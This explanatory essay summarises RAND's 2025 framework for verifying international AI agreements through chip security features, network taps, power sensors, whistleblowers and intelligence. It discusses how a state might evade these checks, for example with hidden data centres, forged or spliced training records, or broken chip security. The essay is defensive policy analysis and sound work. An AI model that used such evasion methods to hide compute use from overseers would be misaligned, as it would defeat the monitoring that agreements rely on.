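# Six Layers of Verification for International AI Agreements: the 2025 RAND Framework of Baker, Kulp, Marks, Brundage and Heim

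## What must be verified, and what the framework takes from nuclear safeguards

In arms control, verification means checking whether a party to an agreement has followed its rules. States have done this with nuclear material, missiles and weapons tests for more than fifty years. The methods for artificial intelligence are still new, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tried to work out what a full set would look like. The five authors are Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim of RAND, an American policy research organisation, Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol, and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

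Baker and colleagues released the framework in July 2025 as a RAND working paper, a format for sharing early results and inviting comment before formal peer review. They read research on machine learning, computer security, international relations and arms control, and interviewed 18 experts, asking them to point out errors and gaps or to answer narrower technical questions. For each candidate method, they asked how a determined major government might evade it, changed the design to block that route, and repeated the process until another round would have required a separate research project. They did this red teaming (playing the attacker) on paper because many of the devices do not exist yet.

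Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able in principle to establish compliance alone: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They expect that a cheat could probably get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems.

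### Restraint and secrecy

Suppose two rival states both fear that a future AI model could help terrorists build a biological weapon. If only one holds its developers to strict precautions, it weakens its own industry and still faces the same hazard from the other's models. So each may refuse restrictions that both would accept if they could verify the other's compliance. This problem has become less hypothetical since the working paper came out. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

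Verification helps only parties that want an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that a state which expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, however good. Baker and colleagues ask what states could check if there were an agreement they wanted, and do not try to settle whether there is one.

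Even willing parties have secrets that inspections could expose. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit sites, where they could also spy. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

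The difficulty is probably worse with AI. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites this as a model of access without disclosure. By contrast, an inspector checking a rule about what an AI model can do would examine the model itself. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it learned from its data, has the model. The training data and the code are nearly as sensitive.

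Baker and colleagues therefore want the checking done by machines that take in a lot of data but release very little. One candidate is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that runs an approved program on secret data and signs the result without revealing the data. Another is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides physically secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report published the same month and co-written by Brundage, describes a similar scheme that uses purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and one mutually verified data centre for private computations.

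If such a machine outputs only "pass" or "fail", almost nothing leaks, whereas stealing a large model could mean extracting terabytes. A few kilobytes of explanation would help to clear up a doubtful result, but could also give away an algorithm. Daley's main argument is about this trade-off. Daley thinks the old verification problems make one another harder to solve in AI, since better analysis of the records improves detection but also lets the inspecting side infer more than it was meant to know.

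### The parties, the declaration and the scope

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to run AI computations efficiently. A cluster is a group of connected servers containing these chips, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. Developers use clusters for training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights using a large body of data, and for inference, in which the trained model produces outputs for users.

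In the working paper, the Prover is the state or company that must show it complies, and the Verifier is the state or agency that checks. Both terms come from computer security. Nuclear arms control has had both kinds of Verifier, with an international agency checking non-proliferation and the two superpowers inspecting each other directly. Before checking starts, the Prover makes a declaration, a confidential report of which AI chips it owns and what it used them for. The information about use would include weights, data and code, so it needs the protections just described. The information about ownership is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

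The framework covers only large-scale AI compute use, defined as the amount of work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Chips at different sites count together if a single entity controls them. Baker and colleagues decline to give an exact figure, and add that a real agreement might start far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. They explain that the threshold cannot be very low because a rule covering tens of AI chips would require the Verifier to rule out secret stockpiles of ordinary consumer hardware. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s.

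That floor excludes small-scale use. The framework does not cover a narrow model trained on modest hardware, and most of its layers do not cover a small group running a few copies of a frontier model. Baker and colleagues concede that this second gap may matter, since a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. Coverage is also limited within large projects, where the framework can support a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it.

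They also leave out enforcement (what the other parties do about a violation) and which organisation acts as Verifier. They take the rules as given. A Verifier could prove that a model scored below the limit on a safety test even if the test is a poor measure of danger.

### Deriving the four subgoals

The framework starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) distinction between whether what a state declares is true ("correctness") and whether the declaration leaves anything out ("completeness"). The IAEA is the UN-linked body that checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. For decades its inspectors concentrated on declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities came to light in some states whose agreements already covered all their nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). From 1993 the agency worked to verify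 completeness as well as correctness.

Baker and colleagues begin by dividing all of a Prover's large-scale compute use into declared and undeclared. If every declared use complies with the rules, and no undeclared use exists, then every use complies. Each half can fail in two ways. A declared use may break the rules because the Prover lied about it, or because the Prover described it honestly and it was a violation all the same (hoping, say, that nobody would notice a missing approval). An undeclared use may take place on chips that the Verifier knows about or on chips that it does not. That gives four checks, which the authors call subgoals:

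- **1.A:** declared uses are declared accurately. The model and its outputs really came from the training and inference that the Prover reported.
- **1.B:** declared uses, taken as accurate, have the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A:** known clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** no large clusters are hidden from the Verifier.

The framework turns the IAEA's concept of correctness into subgoal 1.A and completeness into all of subgoal 2, and it adds subgoal 1.B. AI needs this addition because an accurate account of how a developer trained a model may leave open whether the model can design a pathogen, whereas an accurate account of how much plutonium is in each store does much to establish whether a state has complied. The split between 2.A and 2.B also closely resembles one in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA lists undeclared processing at declared facilities and undeclared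 activity anywhere in the state as separate things to detect.

If all four claims are true, compliance follows logically. In practice, a Verifier assigns each claim a probability, and Baker et al. suggest that 90 per cent confidence might be enough for some purposes. The IAEA likewise offers "credible assurances" and disclaims absolute ones.

Suppose a rule requires developers to test each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities and forbids wide deployment unless the result is acceptable. A company declares that it trained a model in the spring, tested it in June and released it in July. For 1.A, the Verifier checks that the tested model came from the declared training and that the outputs reaching users come from the same model. Otherwise the company could submit a safe model for testing and release a different one. For 1.B, the Verifier runs the test or confirms the earlier result,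 and checks whether the model was released afterwards. For 2.A, it checks whether the company's known data centres had enough spare time to run a second, untested model. For 2.B, it looks for undeclared data centres. A company could pass three of these checks and still be breaking the rule in a way that only the fourth would detect.

Narrower rules require less verification. If states agreed only to cap how many AI chips each may own, the Verifier would not need to know what the chips were doing, and could take the ownership declarations and carry out only 2.B. A rule requiring that certain work be done, such as a company serving customers the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, needs only 1.A. A ban on certain kinds of training falls in between. The Verifier can skip the details of inference if it has another way to confirm how much computing went into training and how much into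 everything else.

### Why count chips

The framework depends on accounting for one resource, large-scale computing. If all of it is accounted for in permitted work, none is left over for anything else. Baker et al. considered other resources and judged them by how specialised they are to large-scale AI, because the Verifier can then ignore unrelated activity, and by how much physical space they take up, because bulky resources are hard to hide.

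High-end AI chips do fairly well on both counts. Datasets and algorithms take up so little space that a Prover could carry either out of the building on a drive. Generating electricity takes bulky equipment, and large data centres often have their own substations, but power has many other uses and tracing all of a power station's output is difficult. Skilled staff can move to other work. Water hardly helps, because some data centres use a lot for cooling and others use none.

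Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same choice for a much more drastic purpose. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the advance towards superintelligence by limiting the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and tracking chips to verify the limits.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

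Two years before the RAND paper, Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification with AI in mind. Uranium and AI chips both have legitimate uses, so a Verifier must catch misuse without banning the item. Nuclear and AI verification both involve companies as well as governments. In both, even honest parties have secrets they want to keep, and a state may be willing to spend heavily on cheating. An inventory is a sensible place to start in either case.

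Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification systems for non-proliferation, American–Russian arms limits, and test bans. This record is encouraging, but there were few known attempts at serious cheating against those systems, which limits how much it proves. Weaker earlier systems did fail, as inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. That history is the best empirical reason for treating hidden clusters (2.B) as a separate problem. The strong systems also grew out of weak ones, and the IAEA's initially covered only research reactors, so an incomplete first agreement on AI need not be wasted.

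*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviewed 24 of the IAEA's tools and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. The agency's practice of comparing a state's own reports with inspection results and outside information does transfer to AI. The paper gave a low feasibility rating to an itemised list of the hardware in each data centre, which resembles a nuclear inventory, because no central body has the power to demand one. Baker and colleagues set aside the question of who verifies, but their framework relies on ownership declarations of this kind.

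A more basic difference is that enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear verification has also never had to establish what a computer was doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that no comparable method can detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. This seems right about 1.B, where the Verifier has to judge what a model is capable of. The argument is much weaker for 2.A and 2.B, because chips and the power they draw can be physically counted and measured.

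AI computing also has no natural threshold. A bomb needs a minimum mass of fissile material, which gives inspectors a quantity to look for, but no particular number of chips marks a similar point. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time, and a small difference in computing power tends to make a small difference in performance. Any limit negotiators set will therefore be partly arbitrary, as the choice between three inspections and seven was.

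Models can also be copied without removing the original, so a stolen copy would not show up as a gap in the accounts, as missing plutonium does. Counting chips partly solves this problem, since nobody can duplicate a chip and a copied model still needs chips to run. It does not help against a copy that runs below the threshold.

AI also changes quickly. Factories make more chips each year, the chips get faster, and algorithms become more efficient, so a fixed amount of computing yields more capability over time and becomes easier to hide. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely. Their more modest aim is to monitor the newest systems so that states can understand them and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. States that needed more time could also limit chip production, at considerable cost. AI verification does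 have one advantage over nuclear safeguards, in that a few firms dominate the supply chain for high-end chips, whereas uranium and the equipment to process it are relatively dispersed.

The political precedent has weakened. New START, one of the systems with the clean record, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites both as signs that states are putting their effort into deterrence instead of cooperation. Years of effective verification do not guarantee that a treaty will last. Daley therefore calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. If states expect the winner of an AI race to gain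 a lasting monopoly, they may not accept either.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, also draws lessons from past cooperation about what the two countries could and could not verify together. It discusses how to turn a governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, a step the RAND paper mostly sets aside. It divides verification into three approaches (oversight, proof and infrastructure) instead of six layers. Like the RAND paper, it describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need testing before both governments could accept them.

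### The weakest link

A Prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one subgoal, and a rational Prover will pick the one where the chance of being caught is lowest. So a verification regime detects a violation about as well as its weakest subgoal allows, however strong the others are.

As an invented example, suppose a single layer gives the Verifier a 0.9 chance of catching a violation at 1.A, 0.9 at 1.B, 0.8 at 2.A and 0.5 at 2.B. A cheat would choose 2.B and build a hidden data centre, so the regime as a whole has a 0.5 chance of catching the violation. Now add a second layer with a 0.5 chance of detection for every subgoal. If the layers are independent and have detection probabilities p and q, a violation escapes only when both miss it, so the combined probability of detection is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For 2.B, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

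| Subgoal (invented figures) | First layer alone | Both layers, independent | Both layers, failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A: accurate declarations | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1.B: required properties | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2.A: undeclared use of known clusters | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2.B: hidden clusters | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Whole regime (lowest value) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last column covers the case where the second layer misses every violation that the first one misses, perhaps because the same trick or the same corrupt official defeats both, so the extra layer adds nothing. The improvement in the middle column comes entirely from 2.B. A single new method for finding hidden clusters, with the same 0.5 chance of success, would also have raised the regime to 0.75. Perfecting only the checks on declared work would have left it at 0.5.

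Baker and colleagues attach two cautions to the rule. A cheater might not choose the least guarded route if it is very expensive, and a secret data centre costs far more than a false log entry. A cheater might also split a violation between known and unknown clusters, with each part too small to count as large-scale. To guard against this, they suggest a buffer that sets the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole agreement, so that two parts that each fall below it cannot add up to a large-scale violation.

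Baker et al. give no detection probabilities for any of the six layers, and nobody can yet fill in the table with real numbers. They judge the layers to be "largely independent" based on how the layers work, but have not measured this.

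## Layer 1: security features built into AI chips

Manufacturers build security features into the Prover's AI chips so that each chip records what it ran, in a form the Verifier can trust. Some versions of these features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues' framework requires them to be unusually hard to defeat, because the attacker may be the chip's owner, with a government's resources.

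### Secure boot and Confidential Computing

Secure boot is a check at start-up that lets a chip run only approved system software, meaning the firmware and operating system that control everything else on it. Whoever approves that software, normally the chip's vendor, can determine how the chip behaves, for example by making it log every job. If the Verifier does not trust the vendor, it may be possible to revoke the vendor's cryptographic keys and let the Verifier approve the software instead.

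The chip must also hold a private key, a secret number that the system software uses to sign messages, and the Prover must be unable to read or overwrite it. The 2025 study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia fixes a secret in each chip's hardware. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make a signing key, then signs a report identifying the firmware and driver. The signature therefore depends on both the software and the chip.

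For verification, secure boot must be at least tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible traces. Random inspections are then needed to find those traces, unless the chip is tamper-proof and stops working when someone interferes with it. Disabling secure boot, which hardware often allows, also counts as tampering.

Confidential Computing builds on secure boot and lets several parties share secrets for one agreed purpose. For example, the Verifier may have secret test questions and the Prover a secret model. Each side encrypts its data so that only one program, on specific hardware, can open it, and both can read the program's code in advance. The hardware then runs the program and signs the result. The Prover never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare the model for them. To stop the Verifier from using the questions to extract the model, the program can let the tests run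 the model without reading its weights, and can limit the output to "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

### One training run, step by step

In the earlier example, a company trained a model in the spring, tested it in June and released it in July. When its engineers loaded the training job onto the cluster, they attached a label in a fixed format that identified the job as training and listed where in memory the weights and training data would be. They did not have to declare the code separately, because loading it already exposed it to the system software.

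The system software then checks the label against the code and the data moving through the chips. It looks for patterns that real training produces. For example, weights are part of the repeated exchanges in which chips combine their updates, and they are the cluster's main output at the end. Checking only the final output would not be enough, because the company could hide a second model's weights inside a harmless-looking output or generate undeclared training data within the cluster. If the label passes, the chip signs a certificate linking the model to its code and data, which completes subgoal 1.A (accurate declarations). The software can also sign a log of the data for the Verifier to analyse later. The rest of the protocol depends on checking labels reliably despite deliberate obfuscation, which Baker et al. list as an open problem.

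In June the company tests the model for dangerous capabilities. The system software can run the test or certify that the company's test code ran and produced a given result. Alternatively, the Verifier can run the test through Confidential Computing. This completes 1.B (required properties). After the release in July, further certificates can show that the text customers receive came from the model that passed the test.

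The company might still train a forbidden model and delete the certificate. To complete 2.A (no undeclared use of known clusters), the chip can keep a count of its certificates in storage that the Prover cannot edit. The Verifier asks for a signed copy of the count and puts a fresh random number in each request so that the company cannot reuse an old answer.

Each certificate can also record the computing time it covers. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 5 million, the company has to explain the other 2.2 million, equivalent to about 3,000 chips working all month. Offline licensing adds another safeguard by making a chip limit its own functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

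Another loophole is to build a cluster that mixes certified chips with chips that keep no records. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip check that its neighbours run the required software, or that the cluster's main processor list every chip's identity in the certificate.

### Locking chips in hidden clusters

None of this helps with subgoal 2.B, which concerns data centres that the Verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-proof, compliance-locked chips, which refuse or slow down work that has not been shown to comply. In the simplest version, an extension of the licence, every chip slows down unless it periodically receives a message signed by the Verifier, who sends one only after checking the chip's certificates. A hidden data centre would receive no messages, so it would soon become useless even if nobody found it.

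Before this can work, the Verifier must ensure that factories build the lock into every new chip, which requires knowing where all the factories are. It must also find older clusters whose chips have no lock. Baker et al. expect this phase to rely mostly on people and satellite images, so they consider the lock only partly redundant with the other layers' methods for 2.B. A Prover who hides a factory or a large stock of old chips from intelligence agencies also gets past the chip lock, so intelligence and the lock would tend to fail together.

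Locked chips can be used for enforcement as well as verification, because whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI industry. This would make violations easier to stop, but a hostile Verifier could withhold licences from a Prover that had broken no rule. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Another option is to let the Verifier see licences without being able to refuse them. A small, known set of the Prover's chips would issue the licences, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The Prover would need to guard against sabotage of its licensing chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places. This version gives up automatic enforcement, but the Verifier can still see which chips send licence requests.

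### Who designs the tests

The choice of which tests the software runs affects how much the Prover reveals. A fixed program can limit its output to a compliance result, but its designers must foresee every way of disguising a workload. Strict rules on how the Prover formats its code and data would make this easier.

Human auditors can follow up a suspicious result with a new test. But they must see intermediate results to do this, and any output beyond "pass" or "fail" risks a leak. The parties could cap how much information auditors receive, or even physically isolate auditors who volunteer for it.

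An AI auditor could also devise new tests as it goes, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards. In principle, this is the most attractive option. In 2025 Baker and colleagues did not know when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this, and they warned of logistical and cybersecurity problems. Capability looks like less of an obstacle now that models can write machine-checked proofs about compiled code, as described below. Both governments would still have to trust the auditing model, which might be easy to fool even if it is good at analysing code.

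A related choice is how much to publish. Open designs let both sides and outside experts look for flaws, but they also help a Prover work out how to cheat. Baker et al. lean towards publishing some tests and keeping others confidential.

### Why current chips are probably not secure enough

If the security holds, this layer gives the Verifier more transparency than any other. The Verifier can see the code and data directly, whereas devices outside the chip and human sources can only support inferences about them. A frontier model's weights could stay encrypted except on chips with the same protections, so this layer might even cover small-scale use of the model, which most of the framework leaves out.

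Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in the AI chips available in 2025, or in the next generation, are robust. Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's related technologies. Some products have improved, such as iPhones, which are now much harder to break into than in the early 2010s. But hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region used only for security, which would be simpler to protect.

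Other problems come from using one chip both to do the work and to report on it. Better security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and chip companies sell their products on performance. In an agreement between the United States and China, the Verifier may distrust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the Prover controls the building where the chip runs.

Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after production. According to one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and shipments have grown since. Baker and colleagues accept that existing features might be good enough, but they expect that without a major effort, the design will have flaws that a Prover could use to bypass this layer.

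### Securing the whole stack

The remedies apply at every level from the Verifier's software down to the silicon. At each level, the designers disclose the relevant parts of the design, and the Verifier confirms that the real product matches them, searches it for weaknesses, and fixes or avoids any it finds.

The Verifier could check the hardware by taking apart a random sample of chips. Technicians remove the layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. The chip industry already does this when it investigates failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers and the process destroys it, so quick results would require many copies and a lot of equipment. The Verifier must also establish that the declared design contains no backdoor, a problem that much hardware security research avoids by trusting the designer.

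The software looks more manageable. Linux has millions of lines of code, but an operating system built only for verification could omit most of them. Some hypervisors, which isolate workloads from one another, have only tens of thousands. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that, after extensive auditing, one of these would be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

Code this small is also a candidate for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. The working paper described the method as labour-intensive and expressed hope that AI would reduce the work involved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is strong evidence that it has. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had the model Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had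 gone undetected for years.

The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer. Most servers use the x86 design, which is harder to model. A week later, the security firm Zellic published a proof covering a complete x86 program (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Zellic also used frontier models guided by experts. Both projects verify compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

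Proving that a chip logs every job it runs is harder than proving that a library does not crash. It requires definitions of "job" and "logging" that are precise enough for a proof, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing such specifications is now the bottleneck. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI-driven verification has also been applied to hardware designs, but that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A proof about a design also does not show that the factory built that design, so inspecting chips under microscopes would still be necessary.

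### Confidential Computing since the working paper

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Confidential Computing on the H100 left the chip's main memory and its direct links to other chips unprotected. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Encrypting the links matters for training because the chips constantly exchange data.

The protections now cause a fairly small loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with the protections on and off, on a server with eight Blackwell chips. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed and training lost 10 to 13 per cent, while poorly configured inference software lost 30 to 40 per cent. They did not measure traffic between servers, which a large training run would need, or test whether the protections withstand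 attack.

The trade-off with speed has become easier to accept, but security failures continued in 2026, as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) report. Blackwell's protections rely on those of the server's main processor, so a weakness there can undermine the whole system.

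### How long better hardware might take

Baker and colleagues give no dates, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and put into use, assuming political will comparable to the American response to 9/11. They rate a mechanism's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

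| Hardware mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Confidential Computing (trusted execution environments) | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Operating licences added to current chips through firmware | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Protection against reinstalling old firmware | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Secure processor attached to the AI chip (FlexHEG) | Medium | 2–5 years |

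Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and describe them as quick estimates. They also thank Baker, Kulp and Heim for discussion or feedback, so the broad agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

The licences have the shortest range in the table because they could use existing chips, but Scher and Thiergart think they are very unlikely to withstand a state on their own. They suggest adding security cameras or other tamper-evident measures, which would require physical access to the data centres. In 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their work still described current chip security as not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. Mechanisms that need new chips would be delayed further, because replacements would take more than a year, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, to become a large share of the world's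 AI computing power.

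## Layers 2 and 3: network taps and physical sensors attached to AI chips

Layers 2 and 3 use separate devices for verification and leave the Prover's chips unchanged. A network tap copies data travelling between chips. A physical sensor measures a side effect of computing, such as the power a chip draws. Trusted computers then compare these records with the Prover's declaration.

Network taps and physical sensors avoid the worst problems of the on-chip layer. Designers can optimise them for security, whereas an AI chip has to be fast. The parties can attach the devices to chips already in use, buy them from suppliers the Verifier trusts, and replace a faulty design without scrapping the chips. Researchers have broken dedicated security hardware too, so Baker and colleagues claim only that these devices should be easier to secure than AI chips. However, the devices are less precise than on-chip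 mechanisms.

| Subgoal | Layer 2: network taps | Layer 3: physical sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: accurate declarations | Compare traffic with the declared program | Re-run random samples of the declared work |
| 1.B: required properties | Test models on separate trusted chips | Test models on separate trusted chips |
| 2.A: undeclared use of known clusters | Look for traffic that the declared work does not explain | Check that declared work fills the chips' time |
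| 2.B: hidden clusters | Track chips, or lock servers | Whichever of the two methods Layer 2 does not use |

### Devices that both sides can trust

The Prover may suspect that a foreign device in its data centre is there for espionage or sabotage, and the Verifier may suspect that the Prover has tampered with it. Baker et al. suggest that all parties use the same published design, keep it as simple as possible, and perhaps develop it together. The Prover can oversee manufacturing, scan every device and take a random sample apart. The Verifier can seal the devices in tamper-evident cases and inspect some of them at random.

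Keeping the devices off the internet stops them from sending secrets out and prevents the Verifier from sabotaging thousands of servers at once with one command. Inspectors would collect readings on site with an escort, as they do in nuclear arms control.

Analysing the data takes more powerful computers, which are harder to vet. In a trusted cluster, the parties divide control instead. The Verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust their results. The Prover controls the room around them, blocks wired and radio connections, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information comes out. A guard might take a bribe, but the Prover already runs that risk in its own data centres.

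Re-running the Prover's work may require the Prover's type of chip, which could contain a backdoor. The Verifier can have the Prover convert the code for other hardware and then compare the results. The Verifier could also simulate the chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a design for rival states that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Both sides would need to trust only analog components that they can inspect, so they might not have to agree that a complicated chip contains no backdoor, which is probably the hardest part of the vetting. Security would come from repeating computations on redundant machines, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. A version posted on the forum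 LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, requires any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

### What network taps record

The constant traffic between chips during training contains a lot of evidence about what they are computing. In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, each tap logs a random sample of everything entering or leaving the chips attached to it, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. The Verifier re-runs some kernels on trusted hardware to confirm that they do what the Prover says. It then checks whether the declared program, and nothing else, would have produced the recorded traffic.

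When the working paper came out in 2025, nobody had worked out how to match network traffic to the declared code. Developers write training code in a high-level language, and other software turns it into kernels and divides the work among the chips. The Verifier could predict the traffic from the declared code or reconstruct the code from the traffic. Either method would have to work even if the Prover wrote the code to mislead the Verifier.

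Taps would be harder to add inside a server than between servers. Chips in the same server exchange terabytes per second over connections such as Nvidia's proprietary NVLink, and each chip's memory sits in the same package as its processor. Tapping those connections would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and use more open standards, but taps there miss whatever the chips exchange inside a server. A tap recording 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps must sample the data or process it as it passes.

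Network taps also record nothing useful if the chips encrypt their traffic, as they do under Confidential Computing, unless the Prover releases the keys to machines it oversees. Layers 1 and 2 can therefore conflict. Baker et al. suggest using Confidential Computing only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware.

A closely related proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEGs), would attach a secure device to AI chips. Earlier versions focused on locking the server if its work did not comply, and later ones focus more on monitoring traffic. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, which is very little for hardware that would have to resist tampering by a government.

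*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the taps at the edge of the data centre. Taps on every wire that carries information in or out compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. An auditor can later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have a privacy-preserving facility check it. The Prover cannot substitute other data because its fingerprint would not match. This avoids redesigning the connections between chips, and the taps do not have to store the traffic. But the fingerprints do not cover what happens inside the cluster, so the Verifier still has to show that the declared work would turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.

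### Re-running samples of the declared work

In Layer 3, the Verifier tests the Prover's declarations by repeating parts of the work. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, during training. The Verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. For inference, the Verifier re-runs a random sample of prompts.

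A match supports what the literature calls faithfulness, meaning that running the declared work produces the claimed result. The Verifier also needs uniqueness, which means that the Prover could not, in practice, have produced the declaration without doing the work. Otherwise the Prover might invent a plausible history for a model it trained another way.

Random sampling is likely to catch widespread false records but miss isolated ones. Suppose a training history has 1,000 segments and 100 are false. Re-running 22 at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the Prover has instead joined the records of two real training runs, only the segment at the join is false, and 22 re-runs have about a 2 per cent chance of including it. The Verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the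 weights.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed and tested several defences in 2023. The Prover would have to start from verifiably random weights and use the training data in a verifiably random order, which defeats any forgery that depends on carefully arranged data. The Verifier would also check whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had most recently processed, as a genuine checkpoint should. Their experiments gave some support to these defences. In some experiments, random variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of cheating.

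Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but note that the experiments were limited. The 2023 work did not explicitly deal with malicious training code. A fixed random order also does not suit training in which the model generates new data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. The working paper lists more than a dozen possible constraints on forgeries, but nobody knows which combination would be enough. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang go further, writing that no basic technical method for verifying training exists, so rules based on training compute depend on self-reporting.

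Inference is easier to check because the Verifier can, in principle, repeat it exactly. The Prover records the random seeds used to choose words. Some models also process a prompt differently depending on which other prompts arrive with it, so the Verifier re-runs the whole batch.

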